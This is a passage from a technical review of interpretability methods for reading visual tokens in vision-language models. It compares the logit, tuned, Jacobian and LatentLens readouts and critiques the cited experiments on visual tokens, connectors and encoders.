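The effect on the lens follows from the formula. If the removal applies to the same state that the lens decodes, and one leaves out the final normalisation, the score of a word w becomes

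u_w · h′ = u_w · h − Σ_i c_i (u_w · b_i).

Each word's score changes according to how far its unembedding row points along the removed directions. If commas and articles have large components along those directions and c_i is large and positive, they drop down the list and the words below them move up.

This may uncover content or merely select for it, depending on which words move up. In a toy example, the vocabulary is a comma, "bench" and "deck", with unembedding rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the first coordinate is the text direction, with m = 0. For a patch that shows a bench, the state might be (3, 2, 0.5), and the comma ranks first. Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 2, 0.5), and "bench" now ranks first with a probability of 74%. For a patch that shows nothing in particular, the state might be (3, 0.02, 0.01). Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 0.02, 0.01),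 and "bench" again ranks first, but with a probability of 34%, barely above the 33% of a three-way tie.

The removal would thus replace function words with content words whether or not the state contained anything about the image. The new words mostly seem correct in the published examples, however, which is some evidence that it did. With k = 2, the correction at each position depends on just two numbers, which could hardly pick out "refrigerator" in a kitchen and "deck" in another scene, so most of what distinguishes those patches must have been in the rest of the state. But the examples are only 11 patches chosen for display, and Saini and colleagues report neither how often the new word fits its patch nor what happens when one removes the same number of random directions. Also, if they applied the removal several layers before the lens, the layers in between would have computed something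 new, and "bench" might not have been in the original state in this form.

Their second piece of evidence is a probe, a linear classifier that they trained to recognise COCO's 80 object classes from the visual tokens. It performed better after the removal at every layer of the decoder, and they conclude that the text directions had masked visual detail. However, removing directions cannot add information. If P is the matrix that projects them out, a classifier with weights w computes

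w · (P h) = (P w) · h,

so a classifier on the original state could have produced the same scores by using the weights P w. (The mean m only adds a constant.) The improvement must mean either that the projected states are easier to learn from with limited data, or that an earlier removal changed what the later layers computed. The first would still be useful to know, since it suggests that the text directions act as noise for anyone who tries to read the image states. It would not show that the decoder has the same difficulty.

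Removing the directions changes what the models write. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 35.2% to 29.8%, with no loss in the share of real objects mentioned. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 77.9% to 75.1%. These changes make it less likely that the commas are an artefact of the lens alone, but they are not evidence that "bench" is the correct reading of a given patch.

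### Training a model to name its patches

One can also train the model so that the lens works. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki did this by adding a term, which they call Logit Lens Loss, to the ordinary loss. It rewards lens readings of an object's name at image positions inside a marked box and penalises them outside it. For a phrase such as "a woman in a blue shirt", they applied the term separately to "woman", "blue" and "shirt". They trained the connector and small additions to the decoder's weights, and left the rest of the vision encoder and the unembedding matrix unchanged. They compared the result with a model fine-tuned on the ordinary loss only.

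| Test | Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary loss | With Logit Lens Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining an object from the lens's scores (overlap, %) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.4 | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.2 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| "Is there a …?" questions (accuracy, %) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.2 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.8 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
| Pointing to an object's centre (median error, pixels) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13.60 | 12.95 | 9.21 |
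| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.07 | 6.95 | 6.30 |
| General questions, VQAv2 (accuracy, %) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.8 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.5 | 80.6 | 80.9 |

The outlining test uses RefCOCO, a set of photographs with phrases that refer to particular objects. The outline comes from applying a threshold to the lens's scores, so this test measures almost exactly what the extra loss rewards, and a gain is unsurprising. The other three tests use the text that the model generates. The pointing result is the most impressive of these, because the test's object classes did not occur in training. The gains on general questions are very small.

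It is less clear that the gains come from tying image states to words. For the yes/no questions, the extra loss uses boxes that the ordinary loss does not, so a model trained on the same boxes in some other way would have been a useful control. When Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on RefCOCO, its accuracy on the yes/no questions was 87.9% with the extra loss and 86.3% with the ordinary loss, compared with 86.8% before any fine-tuning. This benefit is much smaller than the one in the table.

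The choice of layer is also puzzling. Applying the loss to the last layer gave 93.9% on the yes/no questions, and applying it to layers 13 to 16 gave 91.4%. Yet the image states after the last layer can't affect the text, while those after layers 13 to 16 can. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki attribute the result to the last layer fitting the unembedding matrix best. This may explain why the loss is easier to satisfy there, but not how the answers improve.

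If the lens returns "cat" after this training, that mainly confirms that the training worked and is not independent evidence about ordinary models. The training can also teach words that do not describe the patch. A box around a cat includes some of the carpet, and the loss rewards "cat" at the carpet positions too. For the woman in the blue shirt, it rewards "blue" at the positions covering her face. If a second woman stands outside the box, the loss penalises "woman" at her positions, and the model can't use the phrase to tell which woman is meant because the phrase comes after the image.

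The comparison model, which Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained without the extra loss, is more informative about ordinary models. To measure how well the lens locates an object, they divided its average score for the object inside the object's box by its average score over the whole image. Logit Lens Loss roughly tripled this ratio. Ordinary fine-tuning on yes/no questions about whether an object was present did not improve it, although accuracy on those questions rose by almost four percentage points in both models.

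## How the result depends on the lens

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki made the logit lens work better by fine-tuning the models. Krojer and colleagues left the models unchanged and designed a different lens. On the same visual tokens from 15 models, the logit lens gave a fitting word for 24% of tokens on average, and their lens did so for 68%.

### One operation, three sets of reference vectors

Krojer and colleagues describe lenses that need no training as one procedure. The procedure starts from a list of descriptions d_1, …, d_n, each with a reference vector r_j. It scores the visual token against every reference vector,

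s_j = f(h_i^l, r_j),

and returns the descriptions with the highest scores, usually the top five. To define a lens, a researcher chooses the descriptions, the reference vectors and the similarity function f.

| Lens | Descriptions | Reference vectors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | Vocabulary tokens | Rows of the input embedding matrix | Cosine |
| Logit lens | Vocabulary tokens | Rows of the unembedding matrix | Inner product |
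| LatentLens | Words in captions | The decoder's states at those words | Cosine |

This general form leaves out the logit lens's final normalisation.

Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(h, r) = h · r / (|h| |r|).

The top match can depend on whether a lens uses inner products or cosine similarity. For the state (2, 1), the reference vectors (1, 0.5) and (3, 0) have inner products of 2.5 and 6, so the longer vector ranks first. Their cosines are 1 and 0.89, so the shorter vector ranks first under cosine similarity. The logit lens uses inner products, which gives words with long rows in the unembedding matrix an advantage that may be unrelated to the image.

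Krojer and colleagues publish 20 randomly chosen examples, each showing one visual token decoded with all three lenses. One example comes from layer 16 of a model that joins CLIP to the decoder OLMo-7B. The embedding lens returned "him", "men" and "Boys". The logit lens returned "minority", "mostly" and "oya". LatentLens, their own method, returned phrases such as "older man sitting on wooden bench". A researcher who had only the logit lens would probably have judged this token uninterpretable.

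The lenses sometimes give similar results. At layer 24 of a model built on Llama 3, the embedding lens gave "Gold", the logit lens gave "GOLD" followed by two code fragments, and LatentLens gave phrases listing colours such as orange and yellow. Such agreement is better evidence than any one of these results alone, because the lenses' reference vectors come from different sources and are unlikely to produce the same error.

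### How LatentLens works

The word "stories" has the same row in the input embedding matrix whether the text is about bedtime or tall buildings. After a few layers, the decoder's states at "stories" differ between the two texts because attention has brought in information from the preceding words. LatentLens uses such states as its reference vectors. In one example from Krojer and colleagues, an image patch of a building matched "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories.

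The reference set comes from 2.99 million phrases in Visual Genome, a dataset in which people described marked regions of photographs. Each phrase was run as plain text through the same decoder the vision-language model uses, and every token's state was saved at eight layers (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two at the end of the network). To limit storage, the set keeps a random sample of at most 20 states per vocabulary token in each layer. Building it takes about two hours of GPU time and 26 GB of storage for each decoder.

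To decode a visual token, the researchers compute its cosine similarity with every stored state, including those from other layers. They then return the phrases that contain the five nearest states, with the matched word marked. If the match is a word fragment, they use the phrase to complete the word, so that "b", "elf" and "ry" become "belfry". With the logit lens, researchers have to guess such completions.

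Because of the causal mask, only the matched word and the words before it can affect the match. In one example, a visual token matched "bald" in "the blue shirt the bald man has on". The words "man has on" had no influence on the match, although a reader will naturally take them as part of the description.

### Results on 15 models

Krojer and colleagues trained nine of the 15 models themselves, combining three decoders (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) and training only the connector, on long image captions. The other six are published models. For each model, they sampled 100 patches from 100 images, decoded them at nine layers and asked GPT-5 whether any of the top five words fitted. Averaged over models and layers, GPT-5 found a fitting word for 68% of visual tokens with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit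 lens.

The choice of layers contributes to the gap between the logit lens and LatentLens. For Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the layers tested were 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 26 and 27, so four of the nine fall at or before layer 4. The logit lens scores lowest in these early layers, below 25% in all nine models trained for the study. In the OLMo models it reached 60 to 80% at layers 24 and 30, about as good as LatentLens, which fell to around 53% in the final layer of some of them. Evenly spaced layers would therefore narrow the gap but not close it, because the logit lens stayed low at every layer in three of the nine models, including Llama 3 with SigLIP.

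With the embedding lens, 34 to 62% of visual tokens in the OLMo models had a fitting word among the five nearest rows of the embedding matrix, starting at the decoder's input. Neo and colleagues' claim that the connector's outputs have no semantic meaning when decoded through the vocabulary is therefore wrong for these models. It holds up better for the Qwen2 models, where the figure was below 20%.

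Results on the published models vary more. LatentLens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D and 78% on Molmo-72B, 55 to 62% on Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and only 33 to 35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The abstract's claim that most visual tokens are interpretable in all the models studied is therefore too strong. The six published models average a little under 60%. The overall average is 68%, which implies about 75% for the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained. The overall figure thus depends heavily on models that have a fixed decoder and a shared recipe, and few people use such models.

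Krojer and colleagues don't explain the weak results on the two models with 32 and 34 billion parameters. Size alone can't be the reason, since Molmo-72B is larger and did well. The test images may have helped some models, because they come from the validation split of PixMo-Cap, a caption dataset that Molmo's developers created and that Krojer and colleagues used to train their own nine models. A test on unrelated images would show whether this matters.

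### What the judge counts as a match

GPT-5 received the whole image, with a red box around the visual token's patch and its eight neighbours, along with a close-up of the box and the five candidate words. In a grid of 24 by 24 patches, the box covers 1/64 of the image. A visual token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 accepted at least one of the five words.

One success in five is a generous criterion. If each word fitted independently with probability q, the share of visual tokens that passed would be

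1 − (1 − q)^5.

A pass rate of 68% then requires a q of only about 20%. The true share of fitting words is probably higher, because the five nearest words often have similar meanings and so are not independent. Still, a 68% pass rate does not mean that 68% of the returned words were right.

GPT-5 could accept a word for one of three reasons:

- **Concrete:** it names something visible in the box.
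- **Abstract:** it describes something related but not visible, such as a mood or an activity.
- **Global:** it names something elsewhere in the image.

The prompt's definition of "abstract" includes anything semantically related to the marked region or the whole image, so "driving" could be accepted for a patch of sky in a street scene. Global matches also count as successes, although by definition the word is wrong for the marked region. Concrete matches made up about 65 to 75% of the accepted interpretations, depending on the models included. If that proportion also holds for visual tokens, between 44 and 51% of the tokens had a word for something in the marked region.

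Even some concrete matches are easy to get, because the most frequent accepted words in this category were "black", "white", "gray" and "brown", and a box of nine patches often contains one of those colours. But colour words made up only 3 to 6% of all nearest neighbours, so they can explain only part of the result.

To check GPT-5, Krojer and colleagues annotated 1,020 cases themselves, with 1.8 annotators per case on average. GPT-5 agreed with them in 84.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement one would expect by chance:

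κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. They report a kappa of 0.68, which corresponds to a chance agreement of about 51%. People often describe this level as substantial. It shows that GPT-5 applied the criterion much as the annotators did, but since the annotators used the same three categories, it can't show that the criterion is a good one.

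Krojer and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the matched words to judge, because it tended to find associations that were not there when given whole phrases. Separately, they checked the phrases around the top word for 50 visual tokens whose top word had already passed. The preceding context helped in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and misled in 8%. The phrases therefore seem useful, but there is less evidence for them than for the words.

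The reference set gives LatentLens another advantage. All the words in it come from descriptions of photographs, so even a random one is more likely to fit a photograph than a random vocabulary token. The other two lenses can return any vocabulary token, including code fragments such as "UnitOfWork". With a random 0.1% of the stored states, LatentLens still averaged a fairly high 58% on three of the models, compared with 72% for the full set. So the score evidently depends little on how precise the descriptions are.

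The best available estimate of how much the corpus and the lenient criterion contribute to the score is 11.7%, which LatentLens scored after 100 training steps, when the connector of the OLMo and CLIP model had seen only 800 examples. At the end of training it scored 71.3%. Its words came from the same captions both times and GPT-5 applied the same criterion, so most of the final score must reflect what the connector learned. But 11.7% may be an underestimate. An almost untrained connector could produce states that match the same few odd words everywhere, and a model trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" still scored about 38%, on generic words such as "background". Judging each patch's words against a different photograph would give a better estimate.

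A visual token's nearest reference vector may not be close to it. At layer 16, the cosine similarity between a visual token and its nearest neighbour often formed two clusters within the same model, one at 0.15 to 0.2 and the other at 0.35 to 0.4. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.4 is far above chance. But at a cosine of 0.4, only 16% (0.4²) of the visual token's squared length lies along the direction of the matched text state. The other 84% may contain visual detail or positional information that the phrase does not describe.

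### Visual tokens at the input resemble text from middle layers

LatentLens searches all the stored layers, so it also shows which stage of text processing a visual token most resembles. In OLMo with SigLIP, most of the nearest neighbours of a visual token at the decoder's input came from layer 8, rather than from layer 1, the earliest in the reference set, as one might expect. In Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, the nearest neighbours came from layer 16 at every stage of processing. Krojer and colleagues call this pattern the Mid-Layer Leap and also report it for all six published models, although in Qwen2-VL-7B the jump at the input is only to layer 4.

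The proposed explanation is that the encoder has already added context to visual tokens before they reach the decoder. A text state represents little more than the word itself in the decoder's first layers, and it takes several layers of attention to add context. This explanation fits Palacios and colleagues' finding that image states can skip the decoder's first six layers with little effect on performance.

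Cosine similarity could also produce this pattern if the text states of layer 16 all share a component that visual tokens happen to have too. Those states would then be nearest to every visual token, whatever the image showed. Krojer and colleagues checked whether a few unusual coordinates dominate the similarities and found no systematic sign of it, but their check would not detect a shared component spread over thousands of coordinates. Subtracting each layer's average state before the comparison would be a simple way to test for one.

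In the nine models with fixed decoders, visual tokens also change direction much less than text tokens. The cosine between a visual token and its own input vector often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers. For text tokens, it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. The smaller change in visual tokens helps explain why the nearest neighbours of some of them come from the same layer throughout.

Length is a likely cause of the difference. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens were longer than text tokens in all nine models, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, but these decoders normalise the state before each part of a layer, so a longer state doesn't lead to proportionally larger additions. If the layers add a vector of length 10 at right angles to the input, the cosine between the result and the input is 0.995 for an input of length 100,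 but 0.10 for an input of length 1. The small drift may therefore reflect the scale of the connector's outputs more than how readily the decoder processes them.

The logit lens may fail partly because some visual tokens keep nearly the same direction through all the layers. Such a token has little chance to approach the unembedding rows, even if its nearest text states are informative.

Qwen2-VL-7B behaves differently. The cosine similarity between its visual tokens and their input vectors starts at 0.96 and falls to 0.10 by the end, while the figure for text tokens starts at 0.15 and stays low. Krojer and colleagues write that the visual tokens still change substantially less than text tokens, which is true in the early layers, but by the end the difference is small. Qwen2-VL's developers trained the decoder on images too, so its layers could learn to transform visual tokens. The finding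 that visual tokens stay nearly unchanged in a fixed decoder therefore may not hold for models in everyday use.

### The tuned lens learns from the output at image positions

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens for text models, to correct for differences between the coordinate systems of the middle layers and the output. For each layer, the lens learns a matrix W and a vector b and changes the state to

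ĥ = h + W h + b

before applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. W starts at zero, so the tuned lens is initially almost the same as the logit lens. Without the normalisation, the score of a word w is

u_w · ĥ = ((I + W)ᵀ u_w) · h + u_w · b,

where I is the identity matrix. In terms of the common procedure, the tuned lens gives each layer its own reference vectors and each word a fixed bonus or penalty.

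Training adjusts W and b until the words decoded at an intermediate layer match the model's final output at the same position. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_w p_w log(p_w / q_w),

where p is the final distribution over the vocabulary and q the one that the tuned lens produces. It is zero when the two are the same.

Krojer and colleagues trained such lenses on only the image positions from 2,000 images, about 1.15 million positions in total. The table shows the average percentage of visual tokens that GPT-5 judged interpretable.

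| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The tuned lens helped slightly in one model and did worse than the logit lens in the other three. In OLMo with CLIP, it raised the score in the early layers, but between layers 24 and 31 the score dropped by 31 to 44 percentage points.

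The tuned lens's training target may explain both the gain in the early layers of OLMo and the loss in the late ones, though nobody appears to have tested this. The lens learns to reproduce the decoder's final output at image positions, but the decoder's own training loss excludes those positions. If the final output at a patch of grass is a comma, a perfect tuned lens will return a comma at every layer, including a middle layer where the logit lens would have returned the more readable "grass". In the early layers, the logit lens finds almost nothing, so even a poor approximation of the final output can be an improvement.

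The size of the late drop is still puzzling. At layer 31 of a 32-layer decoder, hardly anything remains to correct, so W and b should stay close to zero. The optimisation may have gone wrong there. One could train the tuned lens on text positions, where the decoder was trained to predict the next token, and then apply it to the image positions. If the lens still failed, its original training target at the image positions would not be the main problem.

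### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens uses the effect of a state on later outputs instead of its resemblance to them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it for Anthropic's Claude models. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one coordinate of a final state for a small change in one coordinate of the intermediate state. For each layer l, they average these matrices:

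J_l = E[∂h_t′^L / ∂h_t^l],

where L is the last layer. The average runs over positions t, over positions t′ at or after t, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pre-training text. The lens then computes

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h)).

A two-coordinate example shows what J_l does. Suppose the unembedding row for "the" is (1, 0) and the row for "dog" is (0, 1). At some middle layer, the decoder represents dogs in the first coordinate, and later layers move this information to the second. The logit lens decodes the state (3, 0) as "the". If J_l has the rows (0.2, 0) and (1, 1), it maps this state to (0.6, 3), which decodes to "dog".

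If J_l is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens. It also fits the common procedure. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out, for a decoder with root-mean-square normalisation the ranking depends only on the inner product of the state with

d_l(w) = J_lᵀ Γ u_w,

where Γ is the diagonal matrix of the normalisation's gains. The reference vector for a word is its unembedding row, carried back through the average effect of the later layers.

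Gurnee and colleagues average the derivative over many prompts because the derivative for a single prompt mixes a state's general tendency to produce a word with its particular use in that prompt. They found that the Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. The Jacobian lens also gives interpretable words in earlier layers, though its results are noisy in roughly the first third of the network. The tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the model's answer and miss the intermediate steps, as one would expect from a lens trained to match the output. This is consistent with the explanation for its failure on visual tokens.

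Their paper offers little evidence about images. The introduction mentions an example in which the lens shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognising an image of a face, but the experiments on verbal report, multi-step reasoning and the reuse of concepts in different tasks all use text prompts. They also compute J_l from prompts that resemble pre-training text, so applying the matrix to a visual token assumes that the decoder treats image and text states alike on average.

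In theory, the Jacobian lens suits image positions better than the logit lens, because its derivatives at t′ > t include a visual token's effect on later text positions, which is the only way the token can influence the answer. But in a standard prompt, many of the later positions are also image positions, and including them in the average would reintroduce the problem with the tuned lens.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, changed how the average is computed for vision-language models. They estimate it from images with questions and answers and count only the effects on final states at text positions, partly because the many image positions would otherwise dominate the sum. Among the starting positions t, they give image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight so that hundreds of visual tokens don't outweigh a short question.

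This was not enough to make visual tokens readable. For almost every image, Huang and Wang found the same uninformative entries near the top, such as "photo", "image" and a pair of asterisks. They therefore subtract a reference state μ, which they average over ordinary photographs at the same layer:

score(w) = u_w · norm(J_l (h − μ)).

Ignoring normalisation, the centred lens subtracts from each word's score the score that word would get for an average image. A word such as "photo" that scores high everywhere loses its advantage, and in one example "bicycle" rises much higher in the list. This supplies the baseline that the earlier logit-lens counts lacked. However, the result now shows how a picture differs from the reference photographs, so if people appear in most of those photographs, "person" may rank low for a picture of a person.

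It is unclear how much the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens at image positions. In a test on LLaVA-1.5 with only 39 images, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, a LessWrong post, reports essentially the same results from both lenses on which objects are present. But LLaVA-1.5 may be a favourable case for the logit lens, since that lens does poorly on the Llama 3 models.

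The same scores can also give different descriptions. The usual approach is to list the highest-scoring words. For the last position before the answer to a question about the Canadian flag, Huang and Wang found six forms of "Canada" and "Canadian" among the top eight words, including the Chinese name of the country. Their alternative is to approximate the state, after subtracting an average over other concepts, by a sum of a few word directions:

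h − μ_c ≈ Σ_w a_w d_w, with a_w ≥ 0 and at most k of the a_w different from zero.

Here, μ_c is the average over the other concepts and d_w is the word's reference vector, scaled to length 1. A greedy algorithm adds one word at a time, choosing the direction that best matches the part not yet explained. Once "Canada" is in the sum, "Canadian" explains little more, so a less similar word can be a better match for what remains. "Maple" ranked only 116th in the ordinary list but had one of the five largest weights in the sum. This example comes from a text position, but the method isn't specific to text, so a word missing from a visual token's top five may also be an important part of the state.

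### Readouts that generate text

All the lenses so far take their descriptions from a fixed list. A language model can also generate a description of an internal state. Krojer and colleagues name two methods of this kind, Patchscopes and LatentQA, but do not compare them with LatentLens. Patchscopes copies the state into a different prompt, such as a request for the meaning of a placeholder, and the model then continues the text. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about internal states.

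For visual tokens, the attraction is obvious. A generated sentence could express a relation, such as a cup standing behind a plate, for which no single word exists and which may be missing from a corpus of captions. The difficulty is that the generating model also adds what it knows about language. It chooses each word y_t of the description from a distribution

p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), h, prompt).

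The state h may determine the first few words, while the words already written largely determine the rest. If a state contains only "dog" and "grass", the model may well write that a brown dog is running across a green lawn. The green lawn is a reasonable guess from "grass", but "brown" and "running" would come from patterns in the captions the model was trained on, and a reader could not tell from the sentence that they were not in the state.

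Krojer and colleagues found a related problem in an experiment on 20 visual tokens with fitting LatentLens descriptions. They had GPT-4o write variations of the five phrases nearest to each token. In each of six rounds, they generated 20 variations and kept the five phrases whose final word had the state most similar to the visual token. The best similarity increased for 17 of the 20 tokens, by 0.017 on average.

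The new phrases were not always better descriptions. "Shiny red apples with bright green leaves" became "colorful stamen against green leaves", with an increase in similarity of 0.052. The matched word in both is "leaves", but at most one phrase is likely to be right about whether the leaves are with fruit or part of a flower, and we can't tell which from the higher similarity. In another case, a sign that reads "dried beef king" became a placard that shows assorted meats, so the description changed from words on a sign to a picture.

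A generated description therefore needs a control more than a list of words does. One control is to put a visual token from a different image into the same prompt and compare the two descriptions. Details that appear in both probably come from the prompt or the generating model's tendencies, while details that differ may come from the token's state. However, a change to one early word can alter everything after it. Replacing only part of the state, such as the component along the direction for "dog", would test individual details more precisely.

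If a reader such as LatentQA is trained on visual tokens paired with captions, it may learn to extract information that the original decoder never converts into words. A correct description would then show that the state contains the information, but not that the information is in a form that resembles the decoder's own language. LatentLens gives more direct evidence of that resemblance, because its reference vectors are states the same decoder produces when processing text.

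## Why reading the decoder does not decode the vision encoder

LatentLens, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens all start from a state inside the decoder. By then the encoder's vector has passed through the connector and usually through some decoder layers. The decoded words therefore depend on the encoder, the connector and the decoder, and a paper that presents them as the contents of the vision encoder needs a further argument.

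### The state as a composition

Let x be the image, E the encoder, C the connector and t the text before the image. The encoder computes v_1, …, v_576 from x, the connector turns each v_i into p_i = C(v_i), and the first l decoder layers compute

h_i^l = D_i^l(t, C(v_1), …, C(v_i)).

The list stops at v_i because of the causal mask. If R is the readout, the words at position i are

R(D_i^l(t, C(v_1), …, C(v_i))).

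Changing R, D or C can change these words even when the encoder's output stays the same. In Krojer and colleagues' comparison, changing R alone raised the share of readable tokens from 24% to 68%.

A missing word therefore doesn't show that the encoder lacked the information. Suppose v_i has one coordinate for how much the patch looks like a dog and another for which way the dog faces. If the connector multiplies the second coordinate by zero, patches that differ only in that coordinate produce the same p_i. The connector could also keep the second coordinate but map it to a direction that hardly affects the top five words. In either case, those words wouldn't show the researcher which way the dog faces.

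A word that is present doesn't show that the encoder held it in that form either. Suppose that a picture shows two socks, and that the encoder's output has one coordinate, a, for whether the left sock is red and another, b, for whether the right one is (1 for yes, 0 for no). A feed-forward layer in the decoder can compute

max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a),

which is 1 if exactly one sock is red and 0 otherwise. If the layer adds this number times the direction for "odd" to the state, the lens returns "odd". But no weighted sum of a and b separates the odd pairs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), from the matching ones, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The encoder's output determined the answer without containing a direction for it, and the decoder did the rest. The two coordinates could also come from different patches, because attention can bring them together.

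### The connector at layer 0

At layer 0, no decoder layer has acted, so the state is C(v_i), the connector's output. A readout in the decoder's sequence can't get closer to the encoder than this, but this state still depends on the connector, whose weights come from training on captions and answers.

With a linear connector, p_i = A v_i + b, we can work out exactly what the readout measures. For a reference vector r of length 1, the inner product is

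r · p_i = (Aᵀ r) · v_i + r · b.

Cosine similarity also divides by the length of p_i, which is the same for every r and so doesn't change the ranking. A layer-0 readout is then a set of linear classifiers on the encoder's output. The classifier for each word has weights Aᵀ r and a fixed bias r · b, which depend on the A and b learned in caption training. CLIP's vectors have 1,024 coordinates and the decoder's have about 4,000, so A maps into a subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions. Any part of r at right angles to that subspace affects the score only through b, so its effect is the same for every image.

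If the score for the word "dog" varies with the image under a linear connector, the encoder's output must have a linear component that varies with it. This doesn't follow for a connector with several layers, which could compute that information itself. Krojer and colleagues normally used a three-layer connector. When they replaced it with a single matrix in the model that joins CLIP to OLMo-7B, the share of readable tokens hardly changed (72.1% instead of 72.3%). These figures are averages over all decoder layers, so they don't isolate layer 0. But they suggest that CLIP's output already contains much of this content in linear form, and that the connector's extra layers don't have to create it.

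Researchers can also train the connector explicitly for readability. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* proposes an extra loss that pushes the connector's outputs towards decoder features that already have text labels. If image states become easier to label after such training, we can infer little about the encoder from that improvement.

### One encoder, several connectors

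The best test of the composition argument keeps the encoder fixed and varies everything else. Krojer and colleagues did this by retraining the CLIP and OLMo-7B model under different conditions. They then decoded the same patches with LatentLens and counted how many of the five nearest words each version shared with the original.

| Change | Readable tokens (%) | Words shared with the original (of 5) |
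|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 72.3 | – |
| New random seed | 72.7 | 2.5 |
| Linear connector | 72.1 | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8 | 1.8 |
| Decoder trained as well | 77.8 | 1.9 |
| Top-or-bottom task | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| Top-or-bottom task, decoder trained as well | 42.1 | 0.0 |

The seed determines the connector's starting weights and the sampling of the training data. Changing it replaced about half of the words, even though the seed has nothing to do with the picture or with CLIP. If the five words listed what CLIP represents at that patch, they should not depend on the seed. Krojer and colleagues add that the words from the two runs were still very similar in meaning, so the general topic seems stable even though the exact words change. The reference set contains many near-synonyms, so a slight rotation of the state can swap "tower" for "steeple".

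The top-or-bottom task has a much larger effect. The model learned to answer questions like "Where is the dog?" with a single word, "top" or "bottom". Readability fell by 34 points, and none of the nearest words were the same, even though CLIP supplied the same vectors as it did to the caption-trained model. A researcher who had only the top-or-bottom model might wrongly conclude that CLIP doesn't distinguish a church tower from a cow, when the caption-trained connector recovers both from those vectors.

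We can't tell from this whether the second connector discarded the object information or only stored it in a form unlike text. If the model learned its task, some of the information must have survived, because the answer depends on where the named object is. A classifier trained on the connector's output would show which it did.

In this one model, training the decoder as well raised the readable share by 5.5 points with captions and by 4 points with the top-or-bottom task. Krojer and colleagues had thought the share could rise or fall. It might have fallen because a decoder that can adapt to images depends less on image states that resemble words.

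Readability in the same model also changed during training. After 1,000 of the 12,000 steps, 67% of the visual tokens were readable at layers 0 and 1, but only 17% in the deeper layers. By step 6,000, about 75% were readable in both. Only the connector was being trained, so CLIP and OLMo stayed the same. At step 1,000, the connector was therefore producing vectors that resembled text states, and OLMo's layers were turning most of them into states that LatentLens could not read. Decoding only the middle layers at that stage would have missed information that was readable at the input.

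### An encoder that never saw a caption

DINOv2 was trained only on images, but when it is connected to a decoder, its visual tokens still resemble words about as often as those from the other encoders. With Llama 3, they resembled words more often than the tokens from SigLIP, which was trained with captions.

The names must have come from the later stages. During caption training, the connector learned to map DINOv2's vectors for dogs to places near the decoder's states for "dog". This works only if DINOv2 gives dogs similar vectors that differ from those for cats and sofas. The result therefore shows that DINOv2 separates such categories, but not that it represents them as anything like words.

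The share of readable tokens is also a poor guide to how well the whole model describes a picture. Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o rate captions from their nine models on a scale from 1 to 10. The models with DINOv2 scored 4.3 to 4.5 and the others 6.6 to 7.1, although their shares of readable tokens were similar. One reason may be that a caption needs details such as lettering or the right number of people, while a token counts as readable if just one of five words is acceptable. A high share of readable tokens does not mean that a lot of correct detail has reached the decoder.

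### What the encoder supports and what the model answers

On other tasks DINOv2 is the better encoder. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested four encoders both directly and as part of a vision-language model. Each model joined an encoder to Vicuna through a trained connector and kept the encoder's weights frozen, so the visual features were identical in both tests.

Three of the tasks ask for matching points. One image has a marked point, a second image has four, and the model has to choose the point that corresponds. The match may be the same spot under different lighting or from another angle ("low-level"), the same part of another animal or car ("semantic"), or a part with the same function, such as a handle ("affordance"). For the direct test, Fu and colleagues computed

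cos(v_ref, v_k)

between the encoder's vectors at the reference point and at each candidate k, and chose the highest. For depth, they trained a small network on the encoder's features to predict distance, then compared its average prediction in two boxes. For the odd one out among several objects, they compared a single summary vector per image. For art style, they used the matrix

G = Σ_i v_i v_iᵀ,

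which records how strongly the features occur together over the whole picture, and chose the image with the most similar matrix. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the encoders.

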